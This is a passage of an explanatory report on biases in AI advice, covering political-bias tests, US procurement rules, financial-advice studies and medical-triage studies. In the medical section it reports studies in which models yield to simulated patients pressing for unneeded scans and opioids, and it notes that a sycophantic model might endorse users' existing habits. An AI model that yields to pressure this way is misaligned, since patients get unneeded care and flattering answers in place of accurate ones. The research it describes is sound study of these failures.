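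Human advisors do not change together in this way. When a Canadian advisor retired, only that advisor's clients got someone with different views. For the average advice in Canada to move as far as Grok's answers did in July 2025, thousands of advisors would have had to change their minds in the same week. The nearest human equivalent is the change a French brokerage made to its advisors' screens, which Andries and colleagues studied, but it affected only that firm's clients.

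Central control also makes a leaning easier to correct. Regulators who wanted Canadian advisors to recommend cheaper funds would have had to retrain them one at a time, whereas a developer that can detect a leaning in its model can correct it for all users at once.

### How developers measure political bias

OpenAI and Anthropic both published methods for measuring political bias in late 2025, and both use one model to grade another's answers. The test in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) has about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of a question, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. The neutral question about the Mexican border asks what role it plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative one describes the country as being invaded.

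GPT-5 then grades each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than another
- refusing to answer without good reason

Bias scores run from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, scored as high as 0.138 and 0.107. OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models score about 30% lower. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias, while charged questions produced a moderate amount. Charged liberal questions had the largest effect.

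OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's actual responses show any political bias. But most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a thousand were political, that rate could be close to 10%. The test also leaves out web search, which is one of the stages where a leaning can enter.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports results for six models over thousands of prompts. The method uses pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposing political sides, and checks whether the model handles both equally well. Fortune (2025) lists even-handedness scores of 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) gives 95% for the sixth model, Claude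 Opus 4.1.

Anthropic tries to reduce Claude's political leaning at two of the stages, training and the system prompt. It trains Claude not to sway users on high-stakes political questions or imply that one ideology is better. It also uses the system prompt to instruct Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions and use neutral terms. Claude should be able to pass the "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a view so well that people who hold it would accept the description as their own.

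Neither company's headline figure shows whether a model leans left or right overall. OpenAI's score counts faults in either direction, so a model that erred left half the time and right the other half could score the same as one that always erred left, though only the second would shift its users' average view. A low even-handedness score likewise shows that a model treats the two sides differently, but not which side it favors.

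Scores also depend on the grader. When Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 and the original grader disagreed most about Llama 4, the model with the lowest score. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall (2025) objects more broadly to companies grading themselves, because a model may not detect a bias that it shares and because models' ratings of slant often differed from those of ordinary Americans in his surveys. Hall, who discloses that he is a paid advisor to Meta, proposes that the public do the rating. In his own survey, respondents placed Grok furthest to the left of the major models, although it had come second for even-handedness in Anthropic's test.

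### Neutrality and accuracy

These results can conflict and still all be correct, because they measure different things. Anthropic acknowledged in its post that political bias has no agreed definition or measure. Neutrality could mean declining to answer, giving each side equal space, taking the average voter's position or following the evidence. Brookings cites Stanford researchers who consider perfect neutrality impossible, partly because a moderate position is still a position. The researchers recommend approximations, such as presenting all reasonable views or labeling an answer as not neutral.

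Neutrality can reduce accuracy. In February 2024, someone asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini replied that it was up to each individual to decide. Google quickly fixed that answer, but less absurd cases are harder to fix. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which training models to be truthful made them lean left, and they argue that misinformation is more common on the American right. If so, a model that treated both sides' claims as equally credible would make more factual errors. Whether the research supports this conclusion depends on which statements its designers counted as true, and critics on the right would dispute the choice.

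The same conflict arises outside politics. The Canadian evidence on costs and returns favors passive funds over active ones, so an assistant that gave them equal weight would look neutral but would not reflect the evidence. Hall proposes that models lay out the main positions when a question depends on values and state the answer when the evidence is overwhelming. This is sensible, but someone must still decide which questions belong in each category, and for now the developer does.

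### What the US government requires

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that set two conditions for the language models federal agencies buy. The models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be nonpartisan tools that do not favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Critics object that the order's definition of neutrality is not neutral because it names only one side's ideas.

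*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, gives agencies instructions for applying the order. It restates the principles without the reference to DEI. It required agencies to update their purchasing rules by March 11, 2026, and it expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. Every seller must supply basic documents and a way for users to report biased answers. For riskier uses, agencies can also ask for system prompts, bias test results and details of any changes a reseller has made. If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. National security systems are exempt.

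The neutrality principle bars developers from *intentionally* building in partisan judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. An unintended leaning that comes from pretraining text would not obviously break that rule, although it might break the one on truthfulness. The memorandum also relies heavily on what sellers report about themselves. Hickok (2026) criticizes both this reliance and the memorandum's weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

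Agencies have since taken different approaches. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) put both principles into a mandatory contract clause in May. It also calls for independent testing with paired prompts and for monitoring of gradual changes in a model's answers. Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026) reports that an October 20 memo to military buyers described compliance as mandatory and included sample contract language that they may adapt.

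The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, softened its version. Its June draft barred contractors from embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to the draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final text mostly drops that term and the ban. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time.

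The clause took effect on October 19, 2026. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that a formal rulemaking will follow. None of these rules covers the assistants the public uses, unless a developer gives everyone the version it sells to the government.

GSA's clause addresses sudden shifts by requiring a contractor to report, within seven days, any change that materially increases bias in a model's answers. At xAI, the May 2025 prompt change lasted about a day and the July update lasted 16 hours, so under such a rule both could have ended before a report was due.

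## Leanings in AI financial advice

Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, asked 190 financial advisors and two language models to choose a portfolio for each of the same ten fictional clients, from seven options ranging from very safe to very risky. The published version, summarized in King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), extends the comparison to nine models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. The advisors worked in private banking in Western Europe and answered in late 2019 and early 2020, several years before the models existed. The fictional clients were wealthy, like the advisors' real ones.

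### Projecting advisors and cautious models

The advisors also reported their own holdings and those of their real clients. Advisors whose portfolio share in stocks was one standard deviation higher (about 31 percentage points in this group) had clients whose share was about 0.3 standard deviations, or 5 points, higher. That is roughly 1.6 points for every 10, somewhat less than the 2.5 points that Foerster and colleagues found in Canada. The link was weaker among older and more experienced advisors.

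With the fictional clients, an advisor whose own portfolio was one standard deviation riskier had about 31% higher odds of choosing one of the two riskiest portfolios, but the advisor's own holdings made little difference to the safer choices. Part of the gap may be because real clients, unlike fictional ones, can look for an advisor who shares their tastes.

A language model owns no investments that could bias its advice, but the researchers assigned it some in one version of the prompt. They told the model to act as an advisor with a particular age, career and portfolio, and to disregard any bias from that background. The assigned portfolio still affected the choices of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. When that portfolio was one standard deviation riskier, the model's odds of choosing the riskiest option were more than five times as high. OpenAI's GPT-4o showed no such effect, and Gemini's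 disappeared when the researchers removed the personal details. A bank that gives its chatbot a detailed persona could therefore add a leaning without meaning to.

Most of the nine models in the published study instead leaned toward caution. They recommended safer portfolios than the advisors did, and they reacted less to differences between clients. In the 2025 draft, when the advisors moved up one step on the seven-step scale, GPT-4o moved up about 0.55 steps and Gemini less than 0.4.

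Some newer models, however, recommended more risk than the advisors, and one configuration of GPT-5.2 chose each portfolio about as often as the advisors did. Even that match is weak evidence that individual clients got suitable portfolios, because a model could recommend the risky ones as often as the advisors did but to the wrong people.

According to King's College London, £100,000 invested on the advice of the most cautious AI configuration would grow to about £189,100 in 20 years, compared with £230,700 under the average human recommendation. But a human advisor's typical fee of 1% a year would cut the second figure to about £190,300, and at any fee above 1.03%, the client would end up with more money by following even the most cautious AI configuration. The calculation assumes that the AI advice is free.

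These amounts depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions about returns. In the draft, moving one step toward safety lowered returns by about 1.07 percentage points a year over ten years, but lowered volatility by only 0.35 points. On those numbers, caution is a poor choice for almost anyone. An investor who expects stocks to be more volatile than the researchers assumed would rate the cautious models more favorably. The human average is only a point of reference, since nobody has shown that these advisors were right.

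### How much of the client the advice depends on

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, examined how models respond to differences between clients. To isolate the effect of each trait, they generated 1,000 synthetic clients whose ages, incomes, savings, debts and other traits varied almost independently. GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4 (Nano, Mini and the full model) then divided each client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency.

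To find out which traits drove the answers, the researchers fitted a simpler statistical model that predicted the language model's allocation from the client's traits. They measured how much each trait contributed to the predictions and scaled these contributions so that they added up to 1. Their *feature-concentration score* is the sum of the squared contributions:

FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

If four traits matter equally, the score is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. If one trait contributes 85% and the other three 5% each, the score rises to 0.73. A score of 1 means that only one trait matters. The score is informative only if the simpler model predicts well, so Ross and Lo also report that model's accuracy.

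For GPT-4o's allocation to stocks, the score was 0.78, and the simpler model explained 88% of the variation. The client's stated risk tolerance was the dominant trait, and Ross and Lo put its weight at 57% to 88% across most models. Income counted for very little. The full GPT-5.4 spread the weight more widely across traits. For stocks alone, risk tolerance carried 88% of the weight in GPT-4o, 69% in GPT-5.4 Nano, 55% in GPT-5.4 and 54% in GPT-5.4 Mini.

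Ross and Lo call this pattern *heuristic collapse*. Standards for investment advice require an advisor to consider both a client's capacity for risk and their willingness to take it. Suppose a 30-year-old with a secure income and a 68-year-old with large debts both describe themselves as aggressive investors. GPT-4o would tend to recommend similar amounts of stock to both, although the older client has much less time to recover from a crash. The written explanation might mention the debts and the age, so a client could easily believe these had shaped the advice.

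A high score can be justified. Whether a client had an education goal accounted for 84% of the weight in GPT-4o's allocation to tax-advantaged accounts. One of those accounts was a college savings plan, which is of little use to someone with no education to pay for.

Not everyone regards the reliance on risk tolerance as a defect. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) asked 32 models for portfolios for 64 investor profiles and found the advice generally suitable. The portfolios had historically performed about as well as professionally managed benchmarks. Ross and Lo note that this study found the same dependence on risk tolerance and treated it as broadly appropriate, because portfolio theory gives risk preferences a central role. The disagreement is about whether people can report those preferences accurately. Ross and Lo cite evidence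 that investors overstate their tolerance in rising markets and understate it after losses. If so, a model that relies on each client's stated tolerance will recommend more stocks to many people at once after prices have risen.

Human advisors are a weak standard for comparison, since clients' traits explained little of what the Canadian investors held. GPT-4o's advice was much more predictable from the client's answers, even if it used few of them. The comparison is rough because real portfolios reflect years of trades.

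### When clients' portfolios look alike

Ross and Lo also measured how similar the portfolios of different clients were, using *weighted Jaccard similarity*. For each product, take the smaller of two clients' holdings and the larger. Then add up each column and divide:

J = sum of the smaller holdings / sum of the larger holdings

Here is an example with two made-up clients:

| Product | Client A | Client B | Smaller | Larger |
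|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock index fund | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Treasury bonds | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Savings account | 0% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 80% | 120% |

Their similarity is 80/120, or 0.67. Identical portfolios score 1, and portfolios with no product in common score 0.

The researchers ran each model twice, once without tools and once with an instruction to search the web for interest rates, recent market performance and economic conditions. They measured diversification by squaring each holding's share of the portfolio and adding up the squares, so a lower number means the client's money is more spread out.

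| Model | Similarity between clients, no search | With search | Concentration within a portfolio, no search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Search made every model's portfolios more diversified, though only slightly for GPT-5.4. In three of the four models, it also made different clients' portfolios more alike. GPT-5.4's similarity score rose from 0.36 to 0.43, which means the share of money that two typical clients had in the same products rose from roughly 53% to roughly 60%. Ross and Lo suggest that search leads the models to base their advice on a common set of current products. The instruction probably contributed too, since it told the model to look up the same economic facts for every client.

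It is hard to say how similar the portfolios should have been. Some overlap is sensible, because a cheap index fund suits many people. But the clients ranged from 25 to 75 years old and from conservative to aggressive investors, and their needs were the same with or without search, so those needs can't explain the extra similarity when the models used search. The result may also not apply to ordinary use, because the models never searched when search was merely available, and did so for only 0.7% of clients when the prompt encouraged it.

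### A lifetime of following the advice

A synthetic profile lists every relevant fact in order, which real people seldom do. In the survey by Choukhmane and colleagues, descriptions of personal finances averaged 43 words, and only about a third of them included a dollar amount. A typical request from the study, given in Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, was where to invest $50 now and $25 a month after that.

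The researchers used these prompts to simulate 1,000 people from age 22 to 89. For each year, the computer drew a prompt from a respondent of similar age, income and employment and adapted it to the simulated person. That person then followed GPT-5.2's advice exactly. The computer then drew that year's chance events, such as a job loss or a fall in the stock market, and repeated the process for the next year with the new balances.

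They judged the results by *life-cycle theory*, the standard economic account of how to spread spending and risk over a lifetime. It recommends saving while earning, drawing on savings in hard times and retirement, and usually holding fewer stocks with age. Following the advice would bring most respondents closer to these principles. More than 99% of the simulated people owned stocks, nearly all of them through diversified funds. Individual stocks, gold and cryptocurrency each got a few percent at most. Almost all simulated people over 30 had sizeable savings, while many survey respondents of every age had little saved. Gemini 3 Flash produced similar results.

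This is the strongest evidence that shared advice can help. Much of the benefit came from recommendations people hadn't asked for. Only 6% of respondents brought up emergency funds or other ready cash, but 83% of the model's answers did. Like the Canadian advisors' shared leaning toward stocks, such a push can correct a common mistake even if it isn't closely tailored to each person. Unlike those advisors, the model did not steer people into active funds.

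The good result was not guaranteed. As Choukhmane and colleagues point out, nobody optimized these models to improve household finances, and a sycophantic model might have endorsed what people were already doing. Early evidence suggests that investors act on such advice. Baldinger's *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (2026) found that adopting an AI assistant raised American investors' purchases of index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points.

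The advice was weaker on finer points. After a job loss, GPT-5.2 told people to cut their spending too sharply even when they had savings to draw on. It also recommended little *rebalancing*, which means selling some of whatever has grown in order to return to the intended mix. If a saver has $65,000 in stocks and $35,000 in safe assets, and stocks rise by 30%, the stocks will be worth $84,500, or 71% of the total. To return to 65%, the saver would need to move about $6,800 into safe assets, but the recommended portfolios mostly drifted with the market. Over a long rise in stock prices, they would lean more and more toward stocks without anyone having chosen that.

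To test how much the questions caused these problems, the researchers wrote an "academic" prompt that listed the person's full finances, stated assumptions about returns and taxes, and asked for professional advice based on portfolio theory. With this prompt, the model relied less on rules of thumb and gave better spending advice, but its rebalancing did not improve. The rebalancing problem therefore seems to come mostly from the model, although the simulation may have contributed, because the model received each year's question without a record of the previous year's advice.

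The simulation also assumes that people do exactly what the model recommends, which favors the model. However, the model can give only one answer a year, of 200 words or fewer, and can't ask about missing facts, which puts it at a disadvantage.

### Differences between men and women

GPT-5.2 recommended smaller stockholdings in response to prompts written by women than to those written by men. The difference could have come from what the women wrote or from the model's response to their gender. To separate the two, Choukhmane and colleagues added a random gender label, such as "I am a man", to prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender. About two-thirds of the difference came from the prompts themselves and one-third from the label.

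Women's prompts more often included words such as "family" and "grocery", while men's more often included "strategy" and "crypto", according to Vereckey. A difference in recommended stockholdings compounds over a career. By age 60, simulated savers who followed the answers to women's prompts had about $50,000, or 4%, less than those who followed the answers to men's. The gap was about the same for prompts by people who knew less about finance. People who had never used AI for financial advice ended up with almost $100,000 less than experienced users, because the model recommended that they save less.

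Some of this variation may be justified. Women live longer on average and face different income risks, and Choukhmane suggests a model that uses such facts should state them. The one-third of the gap that comes from the label is harder to defend when the model gives no reason for it. An average over all users would hide the pattern, because a model could recommend the right amount of stocks overall while recommending too much to one sex and too little to the other.

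The result also suggests that people who use the same model may not get the same advice. A model that consistently applies one rule, such as "recommend less risk to people who sound worried", can widen the differences between users and keep them in place for decades.

### Favorite companies

Models also favor particular products. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put 16,200 prompts to seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five times each. They summarized the answers with the *Gini index*, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if a model recommends equal amounts of every product it ever names, and it approaches 1 if a few products receive nearly all the money. The models' averages ranged from 0.92 to 0.95. Stocks had the highest average of the four investment types tested, and all the models tended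 to favor Apple and Microsoft. Prompts designed to remove the bias did not eliminate it.

The Gini index overstates the problem somewhat. Apple and Microsoft are among the largest companies in the world, so a fund that held every stock in proportion to its market value would also have a high Gini index. The models also could not suggest such a fund when the prompt asked for stocks, because their instructions allowed only stock names and amounts.

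Newer models show a similar leaning. ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks research finds* (2026) describes a working paper in which a version of ChatGPT managed a portfolio of about 20 assets, mostly large technology companies. The model kept 18% to 20% of the money in the chipmaker Nvidia throughout, and the portfolio became more concentrated over time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved similarly. The chosen companies appeared in nearly ten times as many news articles as the average firm, and the researchers conclude that media attention drives most of the recommendations. Large companies get more coverage anyway, so the effect of media attention is difficult to separate from the effect of size.

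When different models share a leaning, as they do here, they have *correlated leanings*. A user can't avoid these by switching assistants, and they matter more for the market as a whole than the quirks of a single model.

These findings seem to contradict those of Choukhmane and colleagues, whose models put almost nothing into individual stocks. The results differ because the models were asked different questions. A model will probably suggest index funds to someone who asks how to invest their savings, but Apple or Nvidia to someone who asks which stocks to buy. The same model can therefore correct one user's mistake and encourage another's.

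Preferences for products also appear in ordinary answers. GPT-5.2 mentioned Vanguard's investment products in 6% of its responses, though only 0.4% of the prompts mentioned them. Vanguard is known for cheap index funds, so these mentions may not harm users, but they are worth a great deal to Vanguard.

### What recurs and what varies

*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), a study from Bond University in Australia, is the clearest comparison of current models. It used a *conjoint experiment*, in which researchers vary many traits at once and estimate how each affects the choice. GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each advised the same 1,000 hypothetical investors, choosing for each one a portfolio with 30%, 60% or 90% in stocks. The researchers gave every profile to each model five times to distinguish consistent tendencies from chance variation.

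All three models relied mainly on risk tolerance and on how long the investor planned to stay invested. The weight on risk tolerance is now one of the best-supported findings in this field, since Ross and Lo found it too, as did Fieberg and colleagues. All three models also gave more cautious advice in response to age and marital status. A leaning toward large, familiar companies also recurs, at least when users ask for individual stocks. Fieberg and colleagues also found signs of home bias, the preference for domestic stocks that Canadian advisors passed on to their clients.

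AI models do not all lean the same way on overall risk. The three models in the Bond study differed significantly in how much risk they recommended to identical clients, and the nine models that Baeckström and Matkovskyy tested fell on both sides of the human average. So the claim that AI is too cautious can only describe certain models. An investor could receive noticeably bolder advice after switching assistants, or after a company replaced the model behind their current assistant.

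Findings on gender and race are just as mixed. In the Bond study, only Claude's advice depended on gender, and only Gemini's on ethnicity, by a small amount. Fieberg and colleagues found no gender discrimination, whereas Choukhmane and colleagues found that a label alone changed GPT-5.2's advice. Prompt format may explain part of the disagreement, because a structured profile that states risk tolerance leaves a model less to infer from someone's gender than a vague request does.

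Swarn Chatterjee, Brenda Cude and Gianni Nicolini found larger racial differences in the advice of some free chatbots in August 2025, Quartz reported. DeepSeek recommended 75% in bonds for a household led by an African American man and 30% for otherwise identical households led by a white man or woman. Meta AI, by contrast, recommended the most stocks for the African American man's household, while some other chatbots gave every household the same advice. Because DeepSeek and Meta AI differed in opposite directions, chance may account for some of the results. The seven chatbots also disagreed on simpler matters such as emergency savings, with recommendations for the same household ranging from $19,500 to $37,500. Most of them, however, repeated the traditional rule of withdrawing 4% of savings a year in retirement.

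*When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* reports an experiment in which cues with no bearing on the payoffs changed the investments that eight GPT models recommended, even though the models' probability estimates stayed close to correct. Asking the models only about the odds would have revealed little wrong with them, so a test for leanings has to examine the advice they give when asked in the words ordinary users would choose.

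## Leanings in medical advice, from doctors and from AI

Medicare, the US public insurance program for people aged 65 and over, spends nearly twice as much per person in some regions as in others, even after adjustment for local prices. Patients in the high-spending regions may want more treatment, or doctors there may have more to gain by providing it or sincerely believe that it works better. Treatment records can't separate these explanations because they show only what treatment patients received. In *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences*, Cutler, Skinner and colleagues (2019) tried to separate them by asking doctors and patients about hypothetical cases.

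### Doctors who treat the same patient differently

Every cardiologist in the survey read the same *vignettes*, or short descriptions of patients, so differences in their answers should mostly reflect differences between the doctors. One vignette described a 75-year-old whose severe heart failure caused symptoms even at rest. Guidelines advised against implanting a defibrillator in such a patient, but 62% of cardiologists said they would recommend one at least most of the time. Only 29% would usually discuss palliative care, which aims to keep a patient comfortable, although as many as half of such patients die within a year.

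A separate survey asked Medicare patients, among other things, whether they would like a test that their doctor considered unnecessary (73% would) and whether they would go on a respirator to live another month.

Cutler and colleagues called doctors "cowboys" if they consistently recommended more intensive treatment than the guidelines supported, and "comforters" if they would usually discuss palliative care. About 24% of the doctors were cowboys and 37% were comforters. Across 74 regions, the local shares of cowboys and comforters, together with how often doctors scheduled follow-up visits, explained 62% of the variation in spending on patients in their last two years of life. Patients' preferences alone explained 20%, and adding them to these measures raised the total only to 66%.

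The study's best-known figures are estimates of how much Medicare would save if there were no cowboys, every doctor were a comforter and all doctors followed the guidelines on follow-up visits. End-of-life spending in these regions would fall by 35%, and spending on heart attack patients by 12%. These are shares of total spending, not of the differences between regions, and the researchers call the calculation conjectural.

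The extra treatment did not seem to help. Among 560,392 heart attack patients, those in regions with more cowboys had more expensive care but were no more likely to survive the year. Money also explained little about which doctors became cowboys, and only 9% of doctors reported sometimes treating a patient for the sake of their practice's finances. Like the Canadian financial advisors, many of these doctors seem to have been sincerely mistaken. But the study's estimate of "belief" partly consists of whatever the measured incentives did not explain, so it may include pressures that the survey missed. The samples were also small, averaging about six cardiologists and 20 patients per region, and if patients' preferences were measured poorly, those preferences would look less important than they are.

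Patients who move give better evidence of cause, because the same person is observed in two regions. Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams (2016), whom Cutler and colleagues cite, followed Medicare patients who moved between regions. They attributed about half of the regional difference in spending to doctors and hospitals and half to the patients, including their health as well as their preferences. The share of cowboy cardiologists helped to explain how a patient's spending changed after a move.

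Molitor (2018) found that cardiologists who moved to a region with more or less intensive treatment changed their own practice to match. Treatment choices that look like a doctor's personal conviction therefore partly reflect local norms, so a hospital could not change its habits just by hiring a few doctors from elsewhere.

### When to send someone to the emergency department

AI models also have leanings about how much care people need. The best-studied of these leanings are in *triage*, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested ChatGPT Health, a service OpenAI launched in January 2026. They gave it 60 vignettes, each in 16 versions. In 52% of clear emergencies, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.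 It also recommended a doctor's visit for 65% of the patients who could safely have stayed at home.

Both errors move patients toward the middle of the scale, but from opposite directions, so averaging them could make the service look balanced. The 52% figure is also less reliable than it sounds, because it comes from four vignettes about two conditions, and an asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 missed emergencies. In another test, on textbook emergencies such as stroke, the service missed none.

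A model might miss an emergency because it fails to recognize the danger, or because it recommends emergency care only when the danger is very likely. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, separated the two using decision theory. Any triage rule will miss some emergencies and send some people to the hospital needlessly. If the aim is to keep the total cost of these errors low, a patient should go whenever the probability of an emergency exceeds

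threshold = cost of a needless visit / (cost of a needless visit + cost of a missed emergency)

If missing an emergency is 10 times as bad as a needless visit, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%.

The researchers asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, whether the patient should go to the emergency room. Comparing the answers reveals the model's threshold for recommending a visit. A model that recommends one whenever its estimate exceeds 20%, for example, acts as if a missed emergency were four times as bad as a needless visit.

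The models could distinguish emergencies from other cases better than their recommendations suggested. Given one patient with an emergency and one without, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 would give the emergency the higher probability at least 95% of the time. But they had very different thresholds for referring patients. The last three caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies and needlessly referred 12% to 28% of the other patients. In ChatGPT Health's published results, it caught 48% of emergencies and needlessly referred 10% of other patients. If the three models' rates of needless referral held in ordinary use, a million people without an emergency would receive between 120,000 and 280,000 unnecessary referrals, depending on which model they asked.

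A threshold is also easy to change. When Yamin and colleagues stated in the prompt how much worse one error was than the other, most of the more capable models adjusted their recommendations to match. The Claude models adjusted in the right direction, but not far enough. A company could do the same in its system prompt to make an assistant more or less cautious for every user.

The threshold doesn't explain everything, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than the probabilities from GPT-5-mini, the model it reportedly ran on, would predict. The researchers could not test the service itself because the version in the original study was no longer available. Most models' probabilities were also inaccurate, so a model's 20% threshold may correspond to a quite different level of real risk.

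### How the form of the answer changes the result

Ramaswamy and colleagues made ChatGPT Health answer with one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions, which is not how people use a chatbot. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much these constraints affected the results. On their own asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in only 4 of 25 attempts when it had to give a letter, but in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 of 25 to all 25. Two Claude models correctly chose emergency care in every attempt in both formats.

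The effect reversed on the original study's four emergency vignettes, where six newer models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original instructions and 50% of the time when they answered freely. All the free answers counted as failures told the patient to get medical care the same day, which the graders placed in the "24 to 48 hours" category. Many free answers also told patients to go to the emergency department if a further check turned out badly, advice that a single-letter answer can't include. The test used only one message, so it couldn't show what the patient would do next.

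So the 52% figure is weak evidence of the advice ordinary users get from ChatGPT Health, although the replication did not include that service. The same caution applies to Yamin and colleagues' thresholds, because the models in their study had to answer yes or no.

Newer models do not all err in the same direction. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three of them on questions about breathing problems. Grok 4.1 recommended too little urgency in 13.3% of its answers and too much in 7.3%. The two figures were nearly equal for ChatGPT-5.5, at 4.7% and 5.3%.

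### Scans, referrals and lifestyle advice

For less urgent decisions, models often lean toward recommending more care. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with ten physicians on whether patients could look after themselves at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, though GPT-4o was about as accurate overall (91.7%, compared with the physicians' 90.5%). Models and physicians can therefore be similarly accurate but tend to err in different directions. The comparison probably favors the physicians, since a majority vote among them determined the right answers, and all five models are now old.

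How readily a model recommends something also depends on what could go wrong. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated patients pressed models for care they did not need. The models gave in to 44% of requests for CT scans but only 27% of requests for opioids. The researchers suggest that training text describes addiction and overdose vividly, while the harms of a needless scan, such as radiation and harmless findings that lead to further procedures, are delayed and easy to overlook. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

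Models can also inherit leanings from doctors. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) used a 2017 survey of 137 primary care physicians. The physicians had said which preventive services they would discuss with two patients, in either a 40-minute visit or five spare minutes of a shorter one. They often neglected advice on diet and exercise, even though the original study estimated that it would add a lot to patients' lives.

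Seven models answered the same survey while playing physicians of similar ages and experience. Their rankings closely resembled the real physicians' rankings, with an average correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But in the short visits, only 8.8% of the simulated physicians were likely to raise diet, exercise or weight, compared with 38% of the real ones. Some resemblance was inevitable because the models were prompted to act as physicians working in 2017, but the prompts didn't include any instruction to neglect lifestyle advice even more than the real physicians had.

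The models' overall priorities were not necessarily worse than the physicians'. In most scenarios, four of the seven models chose services with more expected years of life per choice than the physicians did. The models' ratings varied much less than the physicians' ratings. For one patient's short visit, physicians' ratings of a typical service had a standard deviation of 1.39 points on a five-point scale, compared with about 0.55 for a typical model. Less variation is to be expected when one model plays all 137 physicians, but real patients who share a model also get their advice from a single source.

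### The same symptoms in a different patient

An assistant may also give different advice to people with the same symptoms. Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social background. According to a summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often when the patient was labeled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients, and advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. All nine models showed these patterns, so this is another example of correlated leanings.

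*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that Qwen suggested less pain medication for women and more transfers for uninsured patients. The models differed in how biased they were, even on the same task.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of patients' race or sex on ChatGPT Health's triage. OpenAI may have reduced such biases, but the test could not rule out a sizeable effect. The service under-triaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients, and the results are compatible with a true difference from 8 percentage points in favor of Black patients to 14 points against them.

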